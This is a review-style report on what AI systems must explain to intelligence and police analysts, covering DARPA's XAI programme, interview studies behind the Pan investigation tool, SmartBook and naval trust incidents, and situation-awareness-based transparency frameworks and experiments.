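# What an AI system must explain to an analyst who uses its output

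## The analyst, the model's output and the three stages of the task

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that aims to give people usable reasons for a machine-learning system's outputs. People need these reasons because the most accurate systems learn their own internal representations from data, which people cannot read as they would a rule or a checklist. Analysts have a particular need for such reasons because they combine a model's output with other evidence to make a judgement that someone else will act on. Intelligence officers are the clearest example, but a radiologist who reports on a scan for a surgeon and a police analyst who passes a face match to a detective do similar work.

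### Who the analyst is

*AI and expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation. Its author is a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name Martin. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret what they cannot examine firsthand. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, for example, and a military planner cannot walk up to an enemy missile. They act on the analyst's judgement, usually with no means of repeating the work behind it. An analyst who uses a model adds a second delegation by handing some of the looking, reading or forecasting to software, but still answers for the result.

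A developer, who builds or maintains the model, wants to know why it fails so as to repair it, and can inspect the training data or retrain the system, which the analyst can rarely do. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for applicants to a research programme of the US military's research agency, specified a user who knows the problem domain but is not an expert in machine learning. The shape of a hull, or the date on which a human source last had access to the port, means much more to such a person than an account of network layers.

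The affected person is someone who bears the consequences of the decision, such as a suspect, a patient or a ship's owner. They want to know whether they were treated fairly and how to contest the decision. In intelligence work, the affected person often never learns that an analysis existed, so there may be nobody outside the service to catch a bad reason. The analyst and the analyst's reviewers then do most of the checking.

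The system's reasons have to be checkable. They must point to something the analyst can examine apart from the model, such as a region of an image, a particular report or a record of past hits and misses. A confidence score alone doesn't do this. MI5's *Analysing intelligence*, the British security service's description of the job, acknowledges that the intelligence it gathers "often does not show the full picture". An analyst with a partial picture needs to know whether information is missing because there was nothing to find, because collection missed it or because the software filtered it out.

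The reasons must also make sense when the analyst repeats them to people who have never seen the tool. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, including the alternative hypotheses and the biases weighed in each source, do not accompany the finished document. It proposes that AI tools record every step in a searchable log that others can audit. A reviewer with an afternoon to spare could use such a log, but a minister with ten minutes to read one page gets only what the analyst can put into words within the service's analytic standards for written work.

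### Three stages, and a ship at a closed berth

Different parts of the analyst's task call for different explanations, and a definition from research on pilots and other operators helps to separate them. In 1988 Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, defined situation awareness as having three levels, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment" within a span of time and space, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their status into the near future. *Human-AI Teaming* also cites a later meta-analysis by Endsley, which found 47 studies, some of them of military operations and aviation, in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count does not show how many studies looked for this link and did not find it.

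Each level has a matching stage of work. The perception stage involves establishing what is there, by detecting an object, matching a face or transcribing speech. At the reasoning stage, the analyst works out what the observations mean by weighing evidence for and against hypotheses. The prediction stage involves judging what will happen next and how likely it is. The stages need not run in that order, since an analyst may go back to the images after a surprising forecast.

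Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while the stages describe work that software can partly do. A detector may therefore find every ship in a harbour and still leave the analyst with a poor grasp of what is there, because the screen shows boxes without indicating which are doubtful. The committee similarly notes that information held by one member of a human team is no help if the member who needs it does not have it. It adds that people in different roles need to know different things at each level, and that methods exist for listing those needs by role. Researchers have since built frameworks for AI explanations on the same three levels.

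In a fictional case, an analyst is watching a port. At the perception stage, a detector flags a ship at a closed berth. At the reasoning stage, a language-model agent (a language model that can run searches and act on what it finds) searches 4,000 reports, reads 40, cites 12 and concludes that the ship is delivering arms. At the prediction stage, a forecasting model gives a 70% chance that the ship sails within 72 hours. The analyst has to turn these outputs into one judgement for a decision-maker.

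### What counts as an explanation

In this report, an explanation is information given to a particular person, for a particular task, about why a system produced an output. An explanation requirement specifies what that information must include.

A local explanation concerns a single output. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes local interpretation as "knowing the reasons for specific decisions". A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, including where it tends to be strong or weak. For the ship at the closed berth, a local explanation would identify what in this image set off the detector. A global explanation might show that the detector confuses moored barges with cargo ships, or does badly in haze. The analyst needs both, because the global explanation shows how suspicious to be of the detector's flags in general, and the local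 one helps the analyst decide whether this flag deserves that suspicion.

Feature attribution is a common way of producing local explanations. It scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In the simplest version, software covers one part of the image, runs the detector again and records the change. If *f*(*x*) is the detector's score for the whole image and *f*(*x* without part *i*) its score with that part covered, the attribution for part *i* is the difference:

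*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *i*)

Doing this across the whole image produces a heat map. A more elaborate method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near that input. The simple model's weights serve as the attributions. Both methods show the analyst which pixels or words affected the score. They cannot measure whether the berth is really closed, or whether a ship of that shape has an innocent reason to be there.

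Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. It can be tested in principle. If an explanation attributes the detection to the ship's deck crane, removing the crane from the image should change the detector's score. A fluent explanation can fail this test and still persuade. This risk was visible as early as 2016, when DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the announcement that opened the agency's programme, raised the possibility of using story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning from the outside. An explanation made this way is designed to be plausible, so its faithfulness has to be proved separately.

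Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated events occur. A forecasting model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p* that it issues,

P(event occurs | forecast = *p*) = *p*

When the model gives an event a 70% probability, the event should happen about 70% of the time. This applies over many forecasts, so whether a single ship sails or stays neither confirms nor refutes it.

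The remaining terms describe what the analyst does with the output. Appropriate reliance means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and rejecting it when it is right is often called underreliance. An explanation that makes people accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, increases both their agreement with the model and their overreliance, so a survey of how much users trust a tool cannot show that its explanations work.

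### DARPA's analyst

DARPA announced its programme in August 2016 to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its first example of a user was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and needs to understand why it flagged certain activity for further investigation.

The announcement describes an analyst who decides which recommended items deserve more resources and which to report as supporting evidence. The analyst must also discard the algorithms' false alarms and notice drift, which is a change in the algorithms' performance as the data move away from what the model learned on. Every recommended item takes time, because the analyst has to judge whether it supports or contradicts the hypotheses under study. DARPA expected effective explanations to help greatly with all of this. In 2016 this was a hypothesis, and the four-year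 plan included a test in which people would perform tasks with an explainable system and an evaluator would compare the results against existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface.

DARPA acknowledged that more accurate models, such as deep neural networks, tended to be harder to explain than less accurate ones, such as decision trees. It asked for work on several ways to address this. Developers could change deep networks so that they learned features people recognise, or build models simple enough to read, such as lists of rules. They could also probe a finished model from outside and fit an approximate one to its behaviour, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had done. The agency also ranked what explanations might achieve by difficulty. Accounting for individual decisions was the most basic, conveying the model's overall strengths and weaknesses was harder, and enabling the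 user to find and correct its mistakes was hardest, probably beyond most techniques of the time.

Gunning (2017), the programme's manager, put the user's needs as questions in the progress briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Answering "Why did you do that?" requires a local explanation, while answering "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" requires global ones. "Why not something else?" does not quite fit either category, because it concerns an output the system did not give.

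One of the teams later published its lessons in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team concluded that explanations need close tailoring to their scenario, and that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems which are often hard to dislodge. These lessons come from a single team that worked in part on agents trained by trial and error, a setting quite different from intelligence analysis. The second lesson still applies to analysts, who see one output after another and may form a mistaken general picture of the system from correct explanations of individual outputs.

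### From classifiers to agents

The intelligence half of DARPA's programme was mainly about classification, in which a system assigns an image, a video or a record to a category. In 2022 the National Academies committee wrote that AI based on machine learning still generally performed only simple subsets of tasks, such as categorising images. Explaining a classifier means explaining how it gets from one input to one label.

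To answer a question, a language-model agent writes a search query, looks through the results, opens some of the documents, perhaps searches again, decides that it has enough information, and writes its answer. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, and few of them are visible in the finished answer.

The rule-based systems of early AI could print a trace of their inference steps, and DARPA observed that this trace had served as the basis for explanation before opaque learned models displaced it. An agent's log of queries and opened documents brings back a limited form of this trace, but it doesn't record why the model preferred one document to another. When the agent gives a reason in prose, that reason is more output from the same model and may not accurately reflect how the model made its choice.

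### What intelligence services use in 2026

According to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), a US national security memorandum of June 2026 told intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) have planned reorganisations around the technology. Some of the pressure to change comes from within the profession. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without change the intelligence community risks becoming obsolete before it notices.

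Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the clearest public account of what analysts will work with in April. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and intends to put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. They will help to draft key judgements (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, sort incoming material and flag trends. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said of the nearer-term tools. That will be hard to ensure, because drafting a key judgement involves choosing among hypotheses, and an analyst who starts from the draft needs to know what that choice was based on.

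Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it. Government Executive's account does not make that claim, and it reports Ellis's promise that humans will stay in the process. If a report reached a decision-maker without going through an analyst, the decision-maker would have to check it.

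Elsewhere the emphasis is on volume. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster". According to Defense One (2025), use of the Maven platform doubled between January and September 2025 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and makes maps. A year later, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the systems the military had used to analyse data, as reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A platform that replaces several others can put a detection, a summary and a forecast on one screen, where an analyst may find it harder to tell which kind of reason each requires.

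British practice is harder to see, so Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, infers it from leaked documents, procurement requests and official statements. The campaign group believes that agencies use AI to map relationships, track and predict movement and identify targets. The companion report on the UK, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, adds summarisation, translation and picking out key information from a "sea of data". If these inferences are right, agencies already use AI in all three stages.

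Officials describe a human check as the safeguard in these programmes. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" model output, ExecutiveGov reported. He was talking about compliance with the law. To check whether the output is correct, an analyst needs different material: the image the detection came from, the reports the conclusion draws on, and the forecasting model's past record.

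## What analysts say they need explained

*What are you thinking?* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what analysts want explained. The researchers wanted to design a tool that police analysts could question in ordinary English about the people, phones and vehicles in a case. They interviewed eight analysts, four about how they think during an investigation and four about what they would want the tool to explain.

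### From an interview to a requirement

An analyst asked in an interview what a tool should explain has to imagine the tool and recall habits that long practice has made automatic. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods meant to avoid this problem. Researchers study what experienced people notice, know and decide during a real task, and base the design on what they find. Hepenstal's team used one of these methods, the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989. It keeps the interview on a single case the analyst worked on.

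*Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the interview procedure. The interviewer begins with the analyst's day-to-day role, then asks for one memorable investigation that the analyst followed from start to finish. The analyst sketches a timeline of the main events. The two then go back over it, and at each critical stage the interviewer asks what the analyst noticed, wanted to achieve, expected to find and did. The interviewer also asks what a novice might have missed.

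The researchers then break the transcript into statements and infer from each one what the analyst needed to know. One analyst, recalling a kidnapping, described searching every database for the victim's name, from custody records to the vehicles he drove. The researchers turned this into questions someone could ask a tool, such as whether the victim owned a vehicle or had been involved in earlier incidents. They wrote beside each question the answer that would have let the analyst continue.

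The questions are therefore the researchers' reconstruction, and the researchers may have misread the analyst. In a separate study of six defence intelligence analysts, *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram of each analyst's decisions and sent it to that analyst to check.

### Four investigations and 658 questions

Of the four analysts who described investigations, three had worked in policing and one in defence intelligence. The team coded the analysts' questions against the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein developed from the work of fireground commanders, to give the questions a common structure. In this model, experienced people under time pressure recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind. They then know which cues matter, which goals are plausible, what to expect and which actions usually work. The team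 added two headings, for why the analyst wanted the information and what it was for.

One question was whether a named victim had featured in any reported activity. The cues are the victim's name and the word "activity", and the goal is a simple confirmation. The analyst expects the database to hold a matching record. The action is to search for information directly attached to the name. The analyst wants to explore the resulting list further to find new lines of inquiry.

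The team eventually derived 658 questions from the four investigations and sorted them by formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for grouping objects by their properties. The method uses a table with the questions as rows and their attributes as columns. A formal concept pairs a set of questions with all the attributes they share, and the set must include every question that has all those attributes. Ten concepts had an attribute under every heading of the decision model, and the team treated each of these as an "intention", meaning a type of request that the tool could recognise and carry out.

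Each attribute corresponds to a separate piece of code, and the team could describe each piece plainly and list its limits. The tool can then show what it did under headings that also fit the analysts' own accounts of their work. The team hoped that analysts would recognise a search described this way and notice when it was the wrong one.

### What four more analysts found missing

The other four interviewees came from a different organisation, and each had more than ten years' experience. The interviewer took them through a scripted investigation and showed them sample answers, which the team had written by hand. One question was whether any suspects were connected to a man called James White. The answer named two men suspected of assaulting him and gave a "concept match confidence" of 0.92. A longer version added that the system had looked only for the shortest path between White and the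 suspects, so it would not consider more complex connections.

All four analysts saw both versions, two starting with the shorter one and two with the longer. The team meant the samples to start a discussion, not to test one version against the other. The interviewer asked what the analyst would need to understand about a single output and about the whole system, what had helped, and what was missing.

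A researcher's notes yielded 114 distinct statements, between 24 and 34 from each analyst. The same team then applied emergent themes analysis, in which a researcher gathers statements into broad themes and looks for narrower ones inside them. The broad themes turned out to match the working parts of the tool. Across those parts, the analysts were asking for five kinds of help:

- Clarification: what a term, a data field, a search input or a method means.
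- Continuation: information that helps the analyst take the next step in the investigation.
- Exploration: a way into associated data, source documents and the system's processes.
- Justification: reasons for the process the system selected, and the data behind its answer.
- Verification: a means of checking that the system has the right person, has understood the question and is using reliable data, and of seeing how its constraints affect the result.

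Hepenstal and colleagues then matched these needs to the parts of the tool, keeping those that at least two analysts had raised. The numbers in brackets are counts of analysts, out of four.

| Part of the tool | Needs raised | What the analysts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| People and objects picked out of the question | Clarification and verification (3) | Enough detail to confirm that this is the right person or object |
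| Matching the question to an intention | Clarification (3), continuation (2) | Clear language, no confusing score, help with the next question |
| System processes | Continuation (4), verification (4), clarification (3), exploration (2), justification (2) | Which method ran, whether it was correct, and what its constraints were |
| Data | Clarification (3) | The source, how recent it is, and how it is structured |
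| Response | Clarification (4), justification (4), exploration (2) | The underlying data, in impersonal language, with more detail on demand |

System processes are the only part for which analysts expressed all five needs. The team wrote that all the analysts had identified clarification, verification and justification of these processes as crucial, but their table lists only three analysts for clarification and two for justification.

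All four analysts misunderstood the confidence figure. They thought it described the data, but it measured how well the software had matched the question to an intention. Hepenstal and colleagues point out that analysts usually use "confidence" to mean how reliable information is. An analyst who read 0.92 that way would have given the wrong weight to the link to James White's attackers. None of the four asked how the matching model worked, except to learn how to phrase a question and what other analysts had asked before.

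### Why the records behind an answer are not enough

Suppose an analyst asks whether two people are linked and the tool returns "No link found." This might mean that the database holds no connection of any kind, or only that no record names both people, although they share an address or an associate. The tool cannot clarify which by showing supporting records, because a negative answer has none. The analyst needs to know what the tool counted as a link and how far it searched.

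Three of the four analysts raised constraints like these, including information that the process had left out. One was "concerned that info is missing because of search criteria". Hepenstal and colleagues warn that in a live investigation, a misread search could send officers to the wrong location or leave a vulnerable victim unfound. There is a separate literature on methods for explaining such omissions, but the analysts simply wanted the tool to state its limits next to its answer.

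Analysts also have to defend their methods. One interviewee who described an investigation said a principal analyst believed that none of the team would stand up in court if their evidence began with an algorithm. The interviewee also said that "an analyst always has to justify what they have done, so does a system". In Hepenstal and colleagues' study of expertise, four of the six defence analysts described doing this by recording their judgements and caveats in a finished product and keeping an audit trail back to the source reports.

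Users of other tools have also noticed hidden processing. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, quotes one such user in a list of questions for engineers who want analysts to trust their systems. The user complained that a new system only partly applied the markers they used elsewhere, and that it "took a liberal interpretation of Boolean Logic". Someone who types AND expects every result to contain both terms, and will misjudge an empty results page if the software has handled the query differently without notice.

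### Pan and the unknown phone

The team built these findings into a prototype called Pan. The analyst types a question, and Pan shows an identifier beside each person or object it picks out. It then matches the question to one of the ten intentions, searches the database and returns a short answer with a graph of the records behind it, but no confidence figure. A lightbulb icon opens a description of the intention, including its goals, actions and constraints. For a shortest-path search, the description states that Pan will not find longer paths or consider multiple routes.

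Ten analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service then tried Pan on a fictional case based on a real one. An unknown phone had sent the message "I'll buy the gun" to a known criminal's phone, and the analysts had to work out who might own the unknown phone. The researchers paired analysts with similar backgrounds and let only one in each pair open the process descriptions. All ten could see the graph of the data. Because of the pandemic, a researcher operated Pan for them over a video link.

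All ten reached a plausible hypothesis that the evidence supported. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, analysed the timings of what is evidently the same experiment and found that the five analysts who had process descriptions finished sooner. Per ten minutes, these analysts made fewer statements showing that they misunderstood the system (p = 0.005) and had fewer gaps of more than three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). They also made more statements showing that they understood the system (p = 0.042). Their understanding of the case was not significantly better.

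These are one-tailed tests on two groups of five. A strict correction for running five tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the result on understanding the system would no longer be significant. That measure also favours the analysts who had descriptions, since someone who has just read that Pan looks for shortest paths is more likely to mention them.

Two cases show how the descriptions helped. One analyst assumed that no path existed because Pan had found no shortest path. The analyst then opened the description, saw that the search stopped at three steps, and changed approach. Another analyst, who had no descriptions, wrongly assumed that asking for "connections" would return every indirect link, and discounted a key potential suspect.

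After the exercise, Hepenstal and colleagues asked everyone what they might need to know about the whole system. Those who had seen the process descriptions asked for more information about the process, such as "what hasn't been picked up" and what the known limitations were. Those who had seen only the data asked where it came from, which databases the system used and what lay behind an association. They did not ask how the searches worked, although they had misunderstood them. Analysts who don't know that a search has a limit have no reason to ask about it, so a designer who interviews only people like them will gather requirements about data.

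### Interviews about other tools

Pan answered one question at a time. In *SMARTBOOK*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how to draft situation reports from large volumes of news, a task closer to what language models now do for analysts. Before settling on a design, they interviewed ten intelligence analysts with government or military experience, then worked through storyboards with them and had them try each step using search engines and tools such as ChatGPT.

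Eight of the ten analysts judged an AI system much as they would a colleague, by whether it gave dependable information, showed its reasoning and relied on facts they could verify. In the design sessions, the analysts asked for methods they could understand and sources they could trace. They disagreed about how much control they wanted. Four wanted a say in everything from which sources were chosen to how the narrative was structured, while the other six were content to review the result as they would a junior colleague's work. The first four would need the system to explain its choice of sources while it was still working, but the other six could wait for the draft.

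In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, which is older and simpler than Klein's method. Participants recall an event that made them gain or lose trust in a tool, and researchers code which factors were present. The participant's ability to understand what the system was doing was a factor in eight of nine stories from US naval intelligence, including all five about losing trust. One ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice. But a signals collector knew the system well enough to use it for tip-offs and to discount its classifications.

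They also recount how a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft that could not have been there. The sailor did not know that the software labelled each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor needed one sentence explaining this rule, and a heat map of the radar return would not have helped.

The naval stories were early results from a larger collection of 30 incidents. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) searched that collection for the influence of people other than the user and found 27 instances. In ten, trust depended on whether analysts or other experts had helped to develop the tool, and in seven it depended on how people had labelled or prepared its data. One participant objected that the analysts labelling the training data had not been allowed to answer "I don't know". Dorton concedes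 that poor labelling may lower trust simply because it makes the tool perform badly.

Another participant could not tell whether the AI had missed something or had flagged it and a colleague had dismissed the flag. Explaining the model alone would not answer that question. The analyst needs provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what both software and people have done to it. *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, from the British security research centre CREST, starts from a similar premise, that an analyst's interaction with a model is one of many, since other people program the model and may select and prepare its data.

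Across a police search tool, a news summariser and a range of naval systems, analysts asked for much the same things: to trace an output to its source, to know what method produced it, and to know where that method fails. The emphasis varied, which Hepenstal and McNeish (2020) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is to be expected, because an explanation should suit both the person's role and the component it describes.

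The table of needs for the police tool supports their point about components. It lists identifying details for a person's name in a query and a statement of limits for a search method. The evidence about roles is more limited. Two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also tried SmartBook and mainly used its summaries. Gangi Reddy and colleagues report that the two considered data lineage important but secondary to getting information quickly and in the right format.

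### How far to rely on what analysts say

These studies drew on about sixty analysts and other intelligence professionals, assuming that nobody took part twice. The Pan requirements come from much smaller groups. If a quarter of all analysts have a certain need, the chance that none of four randomly chosen interviewees has it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The table of needs includes only those that at least two analysts raised, so it would omit a need this common about 74% of the time. The five needs are therefore better evidence of what to include than of what to leave out. The samples also weren't random, and most participants came from British or North American services. One researcher coded all the statements about Pan. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) had help with its expert evaluation from a wider range of professionals, from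 UK, US and international agencies.

What analysts ask for is not always what helps them, and a larger sample would not change that. The SmartBook analysts asked for traceable sources, and the system provided citations in 97% of its summary sentences. The analysts scrutinised the sources thoroughly at first but checked less as they grew used to the system, and eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. An automated test found that the cited passages fully supported only 69% of the sentences. The citations could therefore protect only analysts who kept checking them. Experiments are needed to test whether the explanations analysts ask for lead to better judgements.

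Things that have little to do with explanation may also raise an analyst's trust. Another user in MITRE's list said that what would raise their trust was "not even the algorithm, but the user interface", which should be sleek and organised. A tidier interface may well make a tool more useful, but it gives the analyst no better grounds for believing a particular output.

Researchers find some needs only by studying the work itself. The defence analysts in Hepenstal and colleagues' study of expertise learned what was normal in their field by reading reports day after day, which let them spot what was unusual. If software extracted names and events into a database, analysts would be spared the reading but could lose that sense of what is normal. The team suggests that such software present its data in a way that still lets analysts build background knowledge. Few analysts would think to ask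 for this in an interview about explanations.

The tools have changed too. Pan chose among ten fixed intentions, so its developers could write down the limits of each search in advance. A language-model agent devises its searches during the run, so a person or program must record the limits of each run, including the queries the agent tried and the documents it never opened. The analysts who commented on Pan's sample answers were content to receive explanations after the result, but each result took a single query. If an agent runs fifty searches, an error in the third may have shaped all the later ones before the analyst sees anything.

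Hepenstal and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2021, when they wrote that explaining each response separately would not be enough and that analysts would need to see how constraints had affected the whole path of an investigation. To find out what analysts need from agents, researchers will have to watch analysts use them. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) argues for this approach in defence, by studying how people adopt AI in the workplaces where they use it.

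## How explanation needs differ between perception, reasoning and prediction

The police analysts who commented on Pan wanted different information about a name, a search method and an answer. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, made a similar division. They sorted what a person needs to know about an AI system using Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a pilot or controller knows about the world. One such scheme comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another from the US Army Research Laboratory.

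### SAFE-AI

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes three levels of explanation for classifiers, robots and planning software. Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why it did so and what this means for the system's goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, and what would have to change to get a different outcome.

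Level 1 seems trivial when a classifier labels a single image, but it is harder when a system takes in thousands of items and produces many results, because someone has to decide which results the user needs to see. Most existing techniques, including feature attribution, belong at level 2. For this level, Sanneman and Shah follow the researcher Tim Miller, who argues that a person asking "why?" usually has a foil in mind, meaning another outcome they expected. An analyst who asks why the agent thinks the ship is delivering arms may mean "why arms and not grain?" or "why this ship and not the one beside it?", and these questions need different answers.

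Level 3 covers both forward simulation, in which the user changes an input and sees what happens to the output, and backward reasoning, in which the user starts from an output and works out what would produce it. A level 2 explanation is often not enough for this. An analyst who knows that a deck crane raised the detector's score can't tell from that whether the detector would miss a ship without one. Sanneman and Shah accept that a skilled user can sometimes work out level 3 from level 2, but the calculation is often too long to do by hand or in the time available.

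They recommend using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to find out what a particular user needs. The designer lists the person's main goals, breaks them into sub-goals, and writes down the decisions each sub-goal requires. The designer then lists the information each decision depends on, at all three levels. One decision in the port case might be whether to ask for a new image of the berth. To decide, the analyst needs to know when the satellite took the current image (level 1), what in it set off the detector (level 2) and whether a sharper image could reverse the result (level 3). Hepenstal and colleagues' interviews started from a case the analyst remembered. Starting from goals can reveal needs that didn't arise in that case, provided the designer has a good list of decisions.

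Sanneman and Shah illustrate the method with a planetary rover that looks for water, overseen by an engineer and a scientist. The two share some information needs, but each gets a separate list because irrelevant information would take attention away from their other work.

The proposed test adapts another of Endsley's methods, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. An experimenter runs a simulated mission and freezes it at random moments to question the participants. The engineer might have to give the battery level, the power needed to reach the next site, and whether the rover can get there and still do its work. Wrong answers show that information did not reach the person, which a satisfaction survey would miss. Sanneman and Shah use the rover as a worked example and do not report running the test on it. They also recommend measuring workload, trust and the team's performance,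 since a well-informed user can still make bad decisions.

If analysts took such a test, their level 1 answers would be the easiest to mark, because a log records which reports the agent opened. Level 2 answers would be harder, because the log does not record the agent's reasons.

### The agent transparency model and its experiments

The army's older scheme, set out by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, describes what a robot or software agent should show its human partner. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans, level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 covers the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. Sanneman and Shah moved goals to level 2, added "what if" questions to level 3, and started from the user's task instead of the agent's workings. The army's scheme has much more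 experimental evidence behind it than theirs.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants managed unmanned vehicles defending a base. An agent proposed plans, some of them wrong, and the participants chose which to carry out. The display showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. According to the National Academies committee's summary, adding the agent's reasoning (level 2) increased correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding projections and uncertainty (level 3) increased correct acceptance by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so it mainly helped people catch the agent's mistakes. Neither response time nor reported workload rose.

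*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a near-replication that separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

They also review an experiment with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays, from level 1 alone to all three levels with uncertainty. Adding projections helped participants predict what the mule would do. It also helped them understand why the mule acted as it did, although level 2 already gave the mule's reasons. The effect on comprehension was modest (η² = 0.061, or about 6% of the variation in scores). Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

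Results were less encouraging with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. Some of its messages gave no reason, some gave a short one such as "Dense Fog ahead", and some added when the information had arrived: "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason reduced complacency and improved their choices. Adding the time removed these benefits but increased the trust participants reported. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

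Chen and colleagues suspect that people found the time ambiguous. This matters to analysts because Pan's interviewees asked for the age of the data, among other things. "Patrol saw fog an hour ago" is harder to misread than "1 hour".

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment in which 131 students each judged 200 recommendations from a tool that was right 75% of the time. Students were faster and more accurate, and found the work less demanding, with a display showing all three levels than with one showing roughly level 1. About half the students also saw whether the tool was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this made no difference overall. When the tool's confidence was low, these students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

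The same paper cites two earlier studies in which fuller displays made people more willing to agree with the tool in general, and a third in which they made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. That conflicts with Mercado and colleagues' result, so designers can't assume that a fuller display will help users catch errors. The average gain in accuracy may also be fairly small. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses an effect of *d* = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation, from the same team's earlier studies to plan a further experiment on the same kind of task.

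Most of these displays added one level on top of another, so the experiments can't show what level 3 would achieve without level 2. Nearly all the participants judged recommended plans one at a time, in tasks where the experimenter knew the answer. None of the experiments compared a detection with a conclusion or a forecast.

### Awareness of the system and awareness of the port

SAFE-AI's levels of explanation are easy to confuse with the stages of the analyst's task because both are based on Endsley's levels. Level 3 of SAFE-AI concerns what the software will do, while the prediction stage concerns what the ship will do.

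Sanneman and Shah distinguish awareness of the AI from awareness of the whole situation, which includes it. The difference is hard to see in their rover example, because the rover's battery is both part of the machine and part of what the engineer has to watch. An analyst's detector is far from the port, so the analyst needs one set of facts about the detector and another about the berth, and can know a lot about either while knowing little about the other.

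Crossing the three stages with the three levels gives nine questions for the port case.

| Stage and output | What did the system do? | Why did it do that? | What would it do under other conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception:** the detector flags a ship at a closed berth | Which object did the detector mark, and in which image? | Did the hull raise the score, or the crane on the quay behind it? | Would the detector also flag a moored barge? |
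| **Reasoning:** the agent concludes that the ship is delivering arms | Which 40 of the 4,000 reports did the agent open? | Why did the agent settle on arms and not machine parts? | Would the agent still conclude "arms" without its one human source? |
| **Prediction:** the model gives a 70% chance that the ship sails within 72 hours | Does "sails" mean leaving the berth or leaving the harbour? | What moved the forecast away from the usual rate for this port? | What would the forecast be if a storm closed the harbour tomorrow? |

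A designer who confused levels with stages would explain each stage only at its matching level. The analyst would get the detector's output, the agent's reasons and some "what if" controls for the forecast, but no list of the reports the agent opened and no warning about barges.

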